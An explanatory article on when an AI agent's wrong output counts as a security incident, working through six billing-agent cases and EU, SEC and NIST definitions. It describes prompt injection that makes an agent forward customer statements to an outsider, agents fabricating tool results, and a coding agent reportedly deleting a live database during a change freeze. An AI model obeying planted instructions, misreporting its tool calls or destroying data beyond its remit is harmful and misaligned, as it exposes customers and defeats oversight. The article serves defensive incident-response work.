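# When wrong output from an AI agent counts as a security incident

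## What an agent can get wrong, and why the label matters

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as email, databases and a command line. Like any language model, it makes mistakes. Someone can rewrite a bad paragraph, but if the agent emails the wrong customer or empties a database table, the organisation has to decide whether the mistake is a bug or a security incident.

A quality failure here means output or action that is wrong or useless but does not impair the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or systems. A security incident is an event that impairs one of those or imminently threatens to. The dispute is over whether a security incident also requires an attacker or someone acting without authority.

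Gartner analyst Craig Porter told a 2026 security conference that organisations share no definition of an AI incident, according to TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*. "There may be no attacker here," he said of the typical case. He forecast that at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions will come from breaches of company policy or misguided AI behaviour rather than malicious attacks. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports an older analysis of 169 AI incidents covered by the media between 1988 and 2021, in which 95% involved no attacker. That figure needs care because it includes discrimination and data drift (a model getting worse as conditions change from those in its training data), which few companies would hand to a security team.

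### How an agent acts

A language model can send an email only by writing a request that other software carries out. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this process for the company's Claude models, and other agents work in much the same way. A developer gives the model a description of each tool and the inputs it takes. The model reads its context (the developer's instructions, the user's message and any documents or earlier results), then either answers or writes a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The developer's code runs that request and adds the result to the conversation. The model reads the result and may request another tool, repeating the cycle until it produces a final answer. For a few tools, including web search, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers.

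Each call runs with either the user's credentials or those of an account the organisation set up for the agent. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describe office agents with delegated access to several data sources at once. They want to link each agent to a specific user so that someone stays accountable for what it does. They leave open how to limit an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need. A database will normally carry out a write request that comes with a valid credential, whatever led the model to send it.

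This is why an agent's errors are a different sort of problem from a chatbot's. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, observe that a model confined to conversation mostly errs in what it represents, through misinformation or bias, whereas an agent's output changes the state of other systems. (The "operational hallucination" of their title is something narrower, an agent repeating the same tool call over and over.)

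### Where the wrong data comes from

The most familiar source of wrong output is hallucination, in which a model states as fact something that is false or that its sources don't support. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess when unsure, like students facing a hard exam, because training and testing reward a plausible guess over an admission of uncertainty. Current models still hallucinate. On the AA-Omniscience knowledge test, the lowest hallucination rate listed in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* is 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. That is a percentage of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, not of all its answers.

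A model that uses tools has more things it can make up. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which models tended to fill in a plausible value instead of asking when a request lacked a detail the tool needed, such as an account number. Agents can also invent the result of a call that never ran. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, found this in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. Much of this happened because the program around the model accepted a tool request and a final answer in the same output, then never ran the request.

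An agent can also reason soundly from the wrong information. *AgentCheck* (2026), a workbench for testing agents, includes a group of faults in which a tool returns bad data with no error code: a stale value, an answer to a different question, an empty result, or contradictory results from two tools. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), failure to retrieve the right context contributed to 105 of the coding-agent incidents (19%), often alongside other causes.

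An agent can also call the right tool in the right format but put a wrong value in the arguments. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) gives swapped identities and wrong dates as examples. If the tool sends data, the wrong person receives it, and if the tool writes or deletes, the wrong record changes. Access controls do not catch this error, because the agent is allowed to make the call. In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a company with eleven agents, where servers refused any call outside an agent's role. The agents still had trouble putting the right values into the calls they were allowed to make.

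A single wrong value also tends to go uncorrected. Gurram ran the same tasks with and without one substitution in the first tool call, such as another patient's identifier in place of the correct one. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52% to 75% with the substitution, even though the agents could see the wrong record and had a chance to correct the error. The study used older models and simulated tools, so these percentages probably do not carry over to current agents.

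The remaining source is prompt injection, in which a person places text in material that the model will read, such as an email, and the model follows it as an instruction. *AgentCheck* includes hidden instructions in a tool's response, a hidden instruction in the tool's description, and an order to send user data to an attacker's address. The resulting call can look exactly like an accidental error in the recipient field, so an investigator has to read what the agent read to tell them apart.

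### Confidentiality, integrity, availability

Security practitioners classify harm to data as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that information reaches only those entitled to it. It is lost when an employee's payslip lands in a colleague's inbox. Integrity means that nobody and nothing improperly changes or destroys information or systems. It is lost when a supplier's bank details change in the accounts without approval. Availability means that those entitled to information or a service can reach it when they need it. A clinic that cannot open its appointment book has lost availability, even if every entry is intact and private.

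Only some events that affect these properties are incidents. NIST's guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt or a software update. Every tool call is therefore an event, and most are unimportant. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause, including a power failure. The guide takes its definition of "incident" from US federal law. It covers occurrences that jeopardise one of the three properties "without lawful authority", as well as violations of law or security policy.

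A vulnerability is a weakness that could be exploited. Vulnerabilities and incidents can each occur without the other. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two events from 2025. Researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but there is no documented harm to a customer. A coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, causing real loss with no attacker involved.

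The registry shows the same split. Of its 487 records, 285 are flaws that researchers disclosed or demonstrated, and only 5 of those did anyone real harm. Another 92 are failures with no attacker, and 87 of those did real harm. Some of the 92 involve autonomous physical machines, but the pattern holds for generative systems that took actions themselves, where 34 of 38 such failures did harm. These counts don't measure how often agents fail, because the registry holds what people chose to publish, and an accident that hurts nobody rarely makes the news. The authors' employer also sells agent security products. The counts do establish that a list of known weaknesses and a list of things that went wrong overlap surprisingly little.

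An error's severity is also separate from its type. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses a model to grade the severity of agent errors from 0 to 10, with exposure of personal data and damage to data integrity at 6 to 8. Invented advice about a drug dose could kill someone and still be a quality failure rather than a security incident. A misdirected email that reveals one customer's name may be a security incident, though a minor one.

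### Six billing-agent cases

Suppose a company runs an agent that handles customer billing. It can look up accounts, send email, and change both the payment records and the ledger, which is the company's system of record (the source it treats as authoritative). Six things go wrong on six different days.

1. A customer asks what she owes, and the agent emails her a balance that it made up.
2. The agent emails a real statement to the wrong customer.
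3. The agent makes up a balance and saves it in the ledger.
4. The agent deletes payment records.
5. An incoming email tells the agent to forward customer statements to an outsider, and it does.
6. An employee asks the agent for help with access settings, follows its wrong advice, and opens customer records to colleagues who should not see them.

Causes and effects do not match one to one. A made-up balance is the same mistake whether the agent emails it to a customer or writes it to the ledger, but the consequences differ. A stranger can receive someone else's statement because the agent picked the wrong address or because an attacker supplied one. And the employee who opened the records did so personally, relying on a few sentences of text.

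### What turns on the label

The label most immediately affects who responds. A quality failure usually goes to the people who maintain the agent, as a ticket. A security incident brings in an incident commander, security analysts, lawyers and communications staff. In the sample division of roles in the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an industry guide, the commander is accountable for declaring the incident and, after consulting the lawyers, for taking the model offline. The responders may also follow different guidance. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, slides for a NIST workshop, propose one set of guidance for attacks on AI systems and another for misuse and malfunction, and they list hallucination under malfunction.

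The fastest harm from a wrong label is lost evidence. Engineers usually try to reproduce a bug, but that may not work with a language model because, as the Coalition for Secure AI points out, the same input will not generally produce exactly the same output. Investigators therefore need the original output, along with the system prompt, the user's prompt, the model's settings and the log of tool calls. The coalition advises making forensic copies before containment. Some of its containment steps, such as resetting an agent's memory or purging its conversation history, can destroy evidence. These steps are also sensible fixes for an agent that is merely malfunctioning, so someone who mistakes the forwarded statements for a glitch could erase the email that caused them.

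Laws such as HIPAA for US health data and the GDPR in the EU require organizations to report some incidents to regulators or the people affected, and the deadlines can be short.

The label also affects what gets fixed. A team that treats the event as a quality failure will naturally look for a better model or prompt, while one that treats it as a security incident will ask why the agent could write to the ledger at all, or email any address. A more accurate model makes a wrong recipient less likely but doesn't change what the agent's credentials allow it to do. Tighter permissions limit that access, but they can't prevent a false figure in a field the agent has to fill.

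Sometimes neither repair is the right one. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant agent in which a logging bug saved an HTTP error page to a cache. The model read the page as news and sent its user a confident report on a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Wu blames the system that fed the model the error page, and the remedy was to clean up what reached the model's context.

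Labelling too many or too few errors as security incidents causes problems. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 messages a day and 1% of them contain a wrong figure. If every wrong figure is a security incident, the security team opens a hundred cases a day and has to find the one that involves an attacker among them. Customers who keep receiving needless notices will presumably stop reading them. The Coalition for Secure AI tells teams to calibrate their alerts against a baseline to avoid false positives, but there is little data on how much harm over-reporting does in practice.

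The opposite error is failing to treat a breach as one. Data keeps leaking or a false record keeps spreading, logs expire, and a notification deadline may pass. In one system that Wu studied, 22 incidents stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days. A person reading the output caught about 70% of the silent failures, while automated checks mostly reported no problem. Because Wu covered a single system and selected only failures that had a silent phase, the numbers don't show how common such failures are. They do suggest that a company should not count on its monitoring to correct a wrong label later. For any single case, the missed breach looks like the worse mistake, since a team can close a case it should not have opened but cannot recover logs it did not keep. This is less clear across thousands of cases a day.

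### Three places to draw the line

On one view, any event that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data is a security incident, whatever caused it. On another, only events caused by an attacker are security incidents. On the third, an event is a security incident when the agent, or a person acting through it, exceeds their authority.

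## The view that any harm to data is a security incident, whatever the cause

If an agent sends a customer's billing statement to a stranger, the stranger can read her details whether the agent picked the wrong address or an attacker supplied it. In either case, she can take precautions only if the company tells her. On the effect view, which is based on the customer's position, the harm to her data is enough to make the event a security incident, and the company investigates the cause afterwards.

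Another argument for this view is that a company can classify an event before it knows the cause. When the first complaint arrives, the company knows that a statement reached the wrong inbox but usually not why. If the classification depends on intent, it has to wait until someone has read what the agent read, and the event will probably stay in the bug tracker by default while the logs expire.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, discusses a similar case in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023). An organisation loses a USB key containing unencrypted personal data. It often cannot tell whether anyone read the files, but it knows that it no longer has them. The board tells the organisation to report the loss on that basis, and considers it aware of the breach from the moment it realised the key was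 missing.

People who hold this view think the company should open a security incident before it knows what caused the harm. They can still consider the cause when deciding how to respond. If an attacker planted an instruction, the company must block the sender and look for other poisoned messages, but if the agent confused two customers, an engineer must fix the lookup.

### Accidents in European law

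EU legislators have largely adopted the effect view. The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, defines a personal data breach in Article 4(12), and the definition has four elements:

- There must be "a breach of security". The EDPB does not limit this to outside attacks and includes internal processing that breaches security principles. Planned maintenance that makes data unavailable does not qualify.
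- The breach must lead to destruction, loss, alteration, unauthorised disclosure or unauthorised access. Data is destroyed when it no longer exists in a form the organisation can use. It is lost when it may still exist but the organisation no longer controls it or cannot get at it.
- Destruction, loss or alteration can be "accidental or unlawful".
- The data must be personal, and it can be in storage, in transit or in some other form of processing. An email on its way to a customer counts as much as a row in a database.

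In the GDPR's definition of a breach, "accidental" applies to destruction, loss and alteration, while disclosure has its own adjective, "unauthorised". A company could therefore argue that its agent had permission to send email, so the disclosure was authorised. The EDPB's three types of breach, however, all include accidents. A confidentiality breach is an unauthorised or accidental disclosure of personal data, or access to it. An integrity breach is an unauthorised or accidental alteration. An availability breach is an accidental or unauthorised loss of access, or destruction. One event can be all three. The board also says that an organisation has clear evidence of a confidentiality breach when an outsider reports accidentally receiving a customer's data and can prove it. Case 2, the misdirected statement, is therefore a confidentiality breach under the GDPR.

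*Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, is one of two newer EU laws that cover more than personal data. It sets cybersecurity duties mainly for medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors. NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or of the services that a system offers. The definition does not mention intent, but an organisation's first warning to the authorities must indicate, where applicable, whether it suspects unlawful or malicious acts. The final report must give the likely root cause. This procedure is consistent with the timing argument, because an organisation can report an incident first and add the cause as it learns it.

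The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. *How does DORA define “ICT-related incident”?* (2025), by Germany's financial regulator BaFin, describes an incident as one or more linked events that the firm did not plan, that compromise the security of its systems, and that have an adverse impact on data or services. Because the definition requires both effects, a firm could accept that its agent had damaged a record but deny that anything had compromised its security. That defence looks weak if "security" means what it does in NIS2, which is the ability of systems to resist, at a given level of confidence, any event that may compromise data. An event that did compromise the data is at least evidence that the systems failed to resist it.

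Both laws also require organisations to prepare for accidents. NIS2 calls for an "all-hazards approach" to protecting systems, and DORA requires financial firms to protect data from poor administration and human error. This makes practical sense because many defences work against both accidents and attacks. For example, a rule that stops the billing agent from emailing a statement to any address not on the customer's account will block the email whether it results from a mix-up or an attacker's instruction.

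None of these definitions covers every change to data. Companies delete old invoices on schedule and disclose records to their auditors without opening an incident. Each law has a word or phrase that excludes such events: "breach of security", "compromising", "unplanned". The effect view therefore needs a baseline of what the organisation meant to happen to its data. DORA's "unplanned" is probably the most useful version for agents. When a model deletes a table using a well-formed request and a valid credential, it is hard to call the deletion a slip, as one would a person's mistyped command, but it is easy to establish that the firm never planned it.

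### What "unauthorized" means to the SEC

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule in 2023 that requires listed companies to tell investors about serious cybersecurity incidents. The SEC defines an incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" on or through a company's information systems that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or any information in them. "Unauthorized" seems to exclude a mistake by an employee, or an agent, who was allowed to use the system.

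The Commission rejected that reading when it published the final rule. "In general, we believe that an accidental occurrence is an unauthorized occurrence," it wrote, adding that an event may be an incident even with no confirmed malicious activity. It gave the example of a company that accidentally exposes customer data, allowing unauthorised access. This is close to case 6, in which an employee follows the agent's bad advice and opens customer records to colleagues. The employee had permission to change access settings, but nobody had authorised the exposure. On the SEC's reading, "unauthorized" describes the outcome, so the employee's permissions do not settle whether this was an incident. The words "in general" allow for exceptions, which the Commission does not specify. Whether "without lawful authority" in the federal definition can be read the same way is a separate dispute.

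The SEC's definition is wider than the European ones in one respect, because an event only has to jeopardise data, whereas under NIS2 it must compromise data. Suppose the agent addresses a statement to the wrong customer and an outgoing mail filter stops it. Under NIS2 this would be a "near miss" rather than an incident. Under the SEC's wording, the company would at least have to consider whether it was an incident. One commenter asked the SEC to replace "jeopardizes" with "results in substantial loss of", but the SEC refused because a company can sometimes foresee serious harm.

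The Commission also added "a series of related unauthorized occurrences" to the definition, since events that are trivial one at a time may be serious together. If an agent with a faulty address lookup sent one statement a day to the wrong address for a year, the company would have to consider those errors as a series. The rule also covers systems that a company uses but does not own, so a company that rents its billing agent from a vendor cannot treat the agent's leaks as the vendor's problem.

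### How breach statistics count errors

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) uses VERIS (Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing), which defines an incident as a security event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information asset. For each incident, analysts record who caused it, what they did, which asset it affected and which of the three properties it compromised. The actions fall into seven categories: malware, hacking, social (deceiving or pressuring people), misuse, physical, error and environmental.

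Error covers anything that someone did, or failed to do, incorrectly or inadvertently. The Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* (2024), which adapts VERIS for Australian state agencies, lists programming errors and malfunctions as examples. Verizon's term for sending data to the wrong recipient is "misdelivery". An analyst would presumably record case 2 as a misdelivery, and case 5, where an outsider's email tells the agent to forward statements, as hacking or a social attack. Both records would show a loss of confidentiality. Information about intent goes in a different column, so the effect view does not discard it.

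VERIS's *Threat Actions* excludes from its error category anything that someone did intentionally, or by default, and that later proved unwise. If a company chose to let its agent email any address in the world and the agent sends a statement to the wrong one, the misdelivery is an error but the company's poor decision is not. An analyst who records only the misdelivery may therefore miss the reason it was possible. VERIS also sorts the parties behind an incident into external, internal and partner, with no entry for a software agent, so two analysts could easily record the same agent's mistake differently.

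Verizon attributes 1,750 of the 22,624 confirmed breaches in the year to October 2025, or about 8%, to its "miscellaneous errors" pattern. Misdelivery, misconfiguration and loss were the most common errors. The share was 12% in the 2025 edition of its report and 25% in the 2024 edition. Verizon also writes that errors caused breaches slightly more often than the year before, so the falling share doesn't show that people have become more careful. Attacks probably grew faster than errors, and the mix of organisations that contribute cases also changes.

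These figures suggest that practitioners treat accidental leaks as security incidents, which is consistent with the effect view, but they give much less reason to think that practitioners treat accidental overwrites the same way. Of the 1,757 incidents in Verizon's errors pattern, 1,750 were breaches, a term Verizon uses only for confirmed disclosure to someone unauthorised. Only the other seven were errors that damaged or blocked data without a confirmed leak. Mistaken deletions and wrong entries must be far more common than that. Verizon's contributors include forensics firms, insurers and law enforcement, and a company has little reason to call any of them about a record it can correct itself.

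### Does every bug become an incident?

The main objection to the effect view is that it counts far too many events as security incidents. If each wrong database entry harms integrity and each stalled request harms availability, the security team becomes responsible for most of the company's bugs. This objection matters more for agents because they act so often.

Some companies made a version of this complaint to the SEC, warning that a definition covering "any information" would lead to over-reporting. The SEC replied that the definition is "not self-executing". When a company identifies an incident, it must assess whether the incident is material, and it must disclose the incident to investors only if it is. Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important when deciding whether to invest.

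The European laws similarly define incidents broadly but require organisations to report only those that meet a higher threshold.

| Rule | What an organisation must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, to the regulator | Any breach, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible |
| GDPR, to the people affected | A breach likely to put them at high risk | As soon as reasonably feasible |
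| NIS2 | An incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report within a month of that notice |
| DORA | An incident with a high adverse impact on systems that support critical or important functions | Separate technical standards set the time limits |
| SEC rule | An incident that is material to investors | Four business days after the company determines that it is material |

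Reporting deadlines start at different moments. Under the GDPR, the time runs from when an organisation is "aware", meaning reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data, and the EDPB allows a short investigation before that point. Under NIS2, it runs from when the organisation becomes aware of the significant incident. The SEC's four days start when the company determines that the incident is material, which may be well after it discovers the event. DORA's threshold is its definition of a "major" incident, which covers only incidents that hit the systems behind a firm's critical or important functions (European Union, 2022).

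In one of the EDPB's examples, a power cut stops a media company from sending its newsletter for several hours. In another, a hospital temporarily loses access to critical patient data and may have to cancel operations. Both have had an availability breach and must document it in a record that the regulator can ask to see. The bar for notification is higher, so the media company probably doesn't have to notify anyone, while the hospital may well have to tell the regulator. The billing company would have to record a single misdirected statement, and whether it also had to report it would depend on what the statement revealed and to whom. The incident would almost certainly not be material to investors.

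The EU may soon raise the threshold for reporting further. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. It would extend the GDPR deadline for reporting breaches to 96 hours, limit reports to higher-risk breaches, and introduce a common template and a single entry point for reports, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. These changes affect when and how to notify, but would not change the definition of a breach. The EU's data protection authorities supported both the longer deadline and the higher threshold in February 2026, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*.

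The Digital Omnibus package had not changed the breach rules by the summer of 2026. The law firm Legance reports in *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026) that negotiators reached a provisional deal on the package's AI Act provisions on 7 May, but that the GDPR part remained much more contested. A joint committee draft report followed in the Parliament in June. In August the EDPB's *Personal data breaches* page still gave the deadline for reporting a breach as 72 hours.

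Separating the label from the duty to notify convincingly answers the fear of needless notices, but it is a weaker answer to the workload problem, because someone still has to document every breach of personal data and assess its risk, including those that require no notice. An agent that misaddresses twenty emails a day creates twenty records a day. A company with that many errors arguably does have a security problem and ought to be counting them. This work is harder to justify for wrong database entries, where a misspelt street name counts as harm to integrity just as an altered bank account number does. An organisation that adopts the effect view will need a quick way to sort such cases, and the legal thresholds are little help because they deal with serious cases.

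### The invented balance

Case 1 is the most awkward of the six for the effect view because it is unclear whether any data has been harmed. The agent emails a customer a balance that it made up. The ledger still has the right figure, the email went to the right person and every system stayed up, but the customer now has a false belief about what she owes.

Alteration is the only result listed in the GDPR's definition that could fit. Suppose the agent looked up a balance of €120 and wrote €210 in the email. A lawyer could argue that it altered personal data while sending it. That argument fails if the agent never looked up the account, because it had no original figure to alter. It would be strange for the label to depend on this, since the customer gets the same email either way. The company would also need the log of tool calls to find out whether the agent had looked up the account.

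Verizon defines integrity as data being complete and unchanged from its original or authorised state, and counts unauthorised insertion as a loss of integrity. But the agent wrote a new email and did not insert the figure into any existing record. The copy in the company's sent folder accurately shows what the customer received.

NIS2 gives the best grounds for calling case 1 an incident, because its definition covers the integrity of services as well as data. A billing service that gives customers made-up balances is not working properly, and since the directive does not define integrity, the term can be read to cover this failure. But that reading would also make every hallucination by a customer-facing agent an incident, as critics of the effect view predict, so defenders of the view have good reason to reject it.

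Case 1 is better classed as a quality failure, which becomes a security incident if the wrong figure reaches the ledger. This assumes that integrity means freedom from improper changes to data, and does not require every statement drawn from the data to be true. It also weakens the argument based on harm to the victim. A customer who overpays by €90 may be worse off than one whose statement a stranger deleted unread, and the intact ledger does not help her. Defenders can reasonably reply that security rules protect the data an organisation holds and that other rules deal with false bills, but then harm to the person is not quite the test they are using.

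The effect view is harder to defend when the balance is false because an attacker hid an instruction in a document that the agent read. The ledger is still intact and nothing has leaked, so under a strict reading the error is again a quality failure, even though an outsider now controls what the company tells its customers. Verizon's scheme includes an asset's function in its definition of integrity and counts manipulating people through phishing as a loss of integrity, so an analyst could say that the attacker compromised the agent itself. But then two identical emails would get different labels only because an attacker caused one of them.

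## The view that a security incident needs an attacker

On the attacker view, those two identical emails should get different labels. A false balance is a quality failure if the billing agent made it up by itself, but a security incident if an outsider planted an instruction that caused it, since somebody is then working against the company and will probably try again.

On this view, only case 5 of the six billing cases is clearly a security incident, because an outsider emailed the agent instructions to forward customer statements. The misdirected statement, the made-up ledger entry, the deleted payment records and the opened customer records all go to the people who maintain the agent. The security team gets far less work than under the effect view. But it also isn't involved when an agent accidentally deletes payment records, even though its members may be best trained to work out what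 is missing.

### How NIST staff divide AI incidents

At a workshop on 14 May 2026, Raunak and Cihon of NIST proposed a division close to the attacker view, between "AI cybersecurity incidents" and "AI-induced incidents". An AI cybersecurity incident is an adversarial compromise of an AI system's security properties, such as a prompt injection, the theft of a model or the poisoning of its training data. An AI-induced incident is harm from the use or failure of an AI system "aside from compromise of security properties". The malfunctions in this group include hallucination and reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its objective by means its designers did not want.

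AI-induced incidents include deliberate misuse as well as accidents. In one example from the slides, a state uses several accounts with an AI provider to run hacking operations. The hackers are clearly attackers, but they have not compromised the AI system. Their victims would presumably treat the break-ins as ordinary cybersecurity incidents.

An accident that harms data is harder to classify. No adversary makes the billing agent delete payment records, so the deletion is not an AI cybersecurity incident. But it harms the availability of data, and the description of AI-induced incidents excludes compromises of security properties. Raunak and Cihon probably meant the security properties of the AI system itself. Their working definition of an AI-induced incident covers harm from any malfunction, so the deletion most likely counts as one, as hallucinations do.

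The placement matters because NIST intends to update its existing cybersecurity guidance for attacks on AI, while its recommendations for misuse and malfunction will focus on harm to national security and public safety. A company that loses its invoices to a faulty agent might find little help in either. These plans are at an early stage. In the slides, NIST asks whether the existing guidance is already sufficient, and it described the workshop as a way to start a dialogue and inform future guidelines.

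At the same workshop, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) listed the roles AI can play in an incident. AI can be the victim or target. It can deceive people, by writing phishing messages for an attacker or acting as a decoy for a defender. It can also make either side more effective. An agent that does the damage itself while working for neither side has no obvious place on this list.

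### What the working definition leaves out

Raunak and Cihon took their working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident from a playbook by the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership between the US cybersecurity agency CISA and private companies. The definition covers any event that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," one of the three security properties of an AI system, of another system that the AI system enables or creates, or of information stored on any of these systems. The word "adversarial" appears in the slides' description of the category but not in this definition. Anyone who thinks the definition requires an attacker has to base that reading on the phrase "without lawful authority".

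That phrase comes from the federal definition of an incident in 44 U.S.C. 3552. The JCDC wording closely follows the part of that definition about harm, but omits the part about violations, or imminent threats of violation, of the law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies.

Suppose a federal agency runs the billing agent, and its security policy requires the agent to use its own account. The agent finds an administrator's password in a settings file and uses it to look up a balance it was allowed to see anyway. No data leaks or changes. This is still an incident under the statute, because the agent violated a security policy. Under the JCDC wording, the agency would have to argue that using the password put some system or data in imminent danger.

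The part of the statute that covers policy violations requires neither an attacker nor harm, so the statute as a whole does not support the view that an incident needs an attacker. An agency that forbids sending personal records to the wrong person could treat the misdirected statement as an incident solely because it violated that policy.

The harm limb is more open to dispute. "Lawful authority" more naturally means a legal power to act, and it would be strange to say that a clerk who mistypes an account number lacked that power. Someone could still read "without lawful authority" to include accidents, as the SEC reads "unauthorized", since nobody with authority approved the deletion of the payment records. On the harm limb's wording alone, the attacker view has a better case than it does under the SEC rule, but it loses most of that advantage when the policy limb is also considered.

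### An industry list built around attacks

The Coalition for Secure AI defines AI incidents broadly and AI security incidents much more narrowly. Its list of AI incidents includes models losing accuracy over time and producing nonsense, as well as attacks, bias and misuse. It sorts security incidents by attack vector and area of impact into those involving data, models, deployment, infrastructure and user interaction. Almost every entry describes something a person does on purpose. The entry for data leakage, for example, describes hackers gaining access to medical records. Hallucination appears only as "hallucination exploitation", in which somebody uses a model's false output to cause harm.

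Two of the entries under deployment do not need an attacker. "Abuse generation" is harmful output, such as profanity, from harmless prompts. "Rogue agentic AI" is an agent taking unexpected actions. The coalition's example is an agent that closes a curtain when its user says "thanks", which is odd to list as a security incident because it harms no data. Including this entry also makes the coalition's treatment of accidents inconsistent, because the billing agent's deletion of payment records could count as rogue behaviour, while its misdirected email does not match the description of data leakage.

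The coalition's procedure also has the timing problem that the effect view avoids. During initial triage, responders confirm whether they have a security incident and classify it by attack category, but they don't identify the actor until the investigation. A team that held the attacker view could presume an attack until it learned otherwise, but then it would open a security incident for every misdirected statement, as the effect view recommends.

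### Why an attacker changes the response

The best argument for the attacker view is that attackers, unlike errors, adapt. If the billing agent confuses customers who share a surname, it will keep doing so at roughly the same rate until an engineer fixes the lookup, so the company can estimate next month's errors from this month's. It can't do the same for attacks, because an attacker whose email address is blocked can use another one, reword the instruction or wait for a holiday weekend. Attackers also look for valuable records, whereas an error that affects one customer record in a million will usually hit an unremarkable one.

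An attack can take more work to contain than an error. A company can stop an error by switching off the faulty tool or returning to an earlier version of the agent. If there is an attacker, it may also have to block accounts, quarantine poisoned documents and search for other ways in, because an attacker who notices a partial clean-up can move elsewhere.

An attack also calls for more forensic work. The Coalition for Secure AI tells investigators to work out whether the attack was targeted or opportunistic, identify the attacker and compare the evidence with intelligence about known threats. It also tells them to keep a chain of custody, a record of who has handled each piece of evidence, and warns that an attacker can target the AI tools they use to analyse the logs. This work is of little use when an agent has mixed up two customers without being attacked.

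Information about an attack is also worth sharing, because other companies can block the attacker's address or search for the same planted email. The coalition encourages responders to submit their findings to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI. A faulty customer lookup at one company is of less interest to others.

This last difference is easy to overstate, because thousands of companies may use the same model and make similar mistakes with it. Aviation has benefited for decades from sharing reports of errors. Kumar and colleagues cite NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary scheme, as a precedent for their registry of agent incidents. Some containment steps also work for both attacks and mistakes. The coalition recommends disabling an agent's tools and reducing its privileges after an attack, and both steps would stop an agent that was deleting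 records by mistake.

A company does need a different procedure for attacks, but that doesn't mean accidents need a different label. The company can open a security incident for both and switch to the attack procedure when it finds signs of an attacker. The case for requiring an attacker is stronger if the company has another process for handling accidents.

### The EU's serious-incident reports

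The EU's AI Act provides one such place. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to the authorities of the member state where it happened. Under the Act, an incident or malfunction counts as serious if it causes one of these outcomes, even indirectly:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
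- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of a link, between the system and the outcome, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The deadline is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

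The definition does not require an attacker, so a model's own error can qualify. If someone tampers with a high-risk system and it injures a patient, the provider has to report that too. Article 73 therefore complements security reporting by requiring providers to report severe harm from AI, whatever the cause.

Article 73 would also miss most of these accidents. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and an agent that answers questions about bills would not normally be one. Even if it were, a company would have to show that losing some payment records amounted to serious harm to property. The misdirected statement has a better chance of qualifying, since the EU treats data protection as a fundamental right, but the GDPR already covers that case based on the effect on the data. A company that took the attacker view and relied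 on Article 73 for everything else would report very few of its agent's mistakes.

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies Article 73 from 2 August 2026. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would postpone the main rules for high-risk systems until no later than December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 applies only to providers of high-risk systems, so postponing the rules that determine which systems are high-risk would in practice also postpone the reports it requires.

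### How much harm happens without an attacker

The attacker view leaves out accidents, which would matter little if accidents rarely hurt anyone. Kumar and colleagues' Agent Incident Registry is the most useful evidence on this question because it records whether there was an attacker separately from whether anyone was harmed.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
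| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw reported through responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the 184 harmful records, 87 (47%) involve failures with no attacker. Among the 81 in which a generative system took the action itself, 34 (42%) had no attacker. A definition that required an attacker would exclude all of these events. Some of the 34 may not have harmed data, so the effect view would not necessarily count every one as a security incident.

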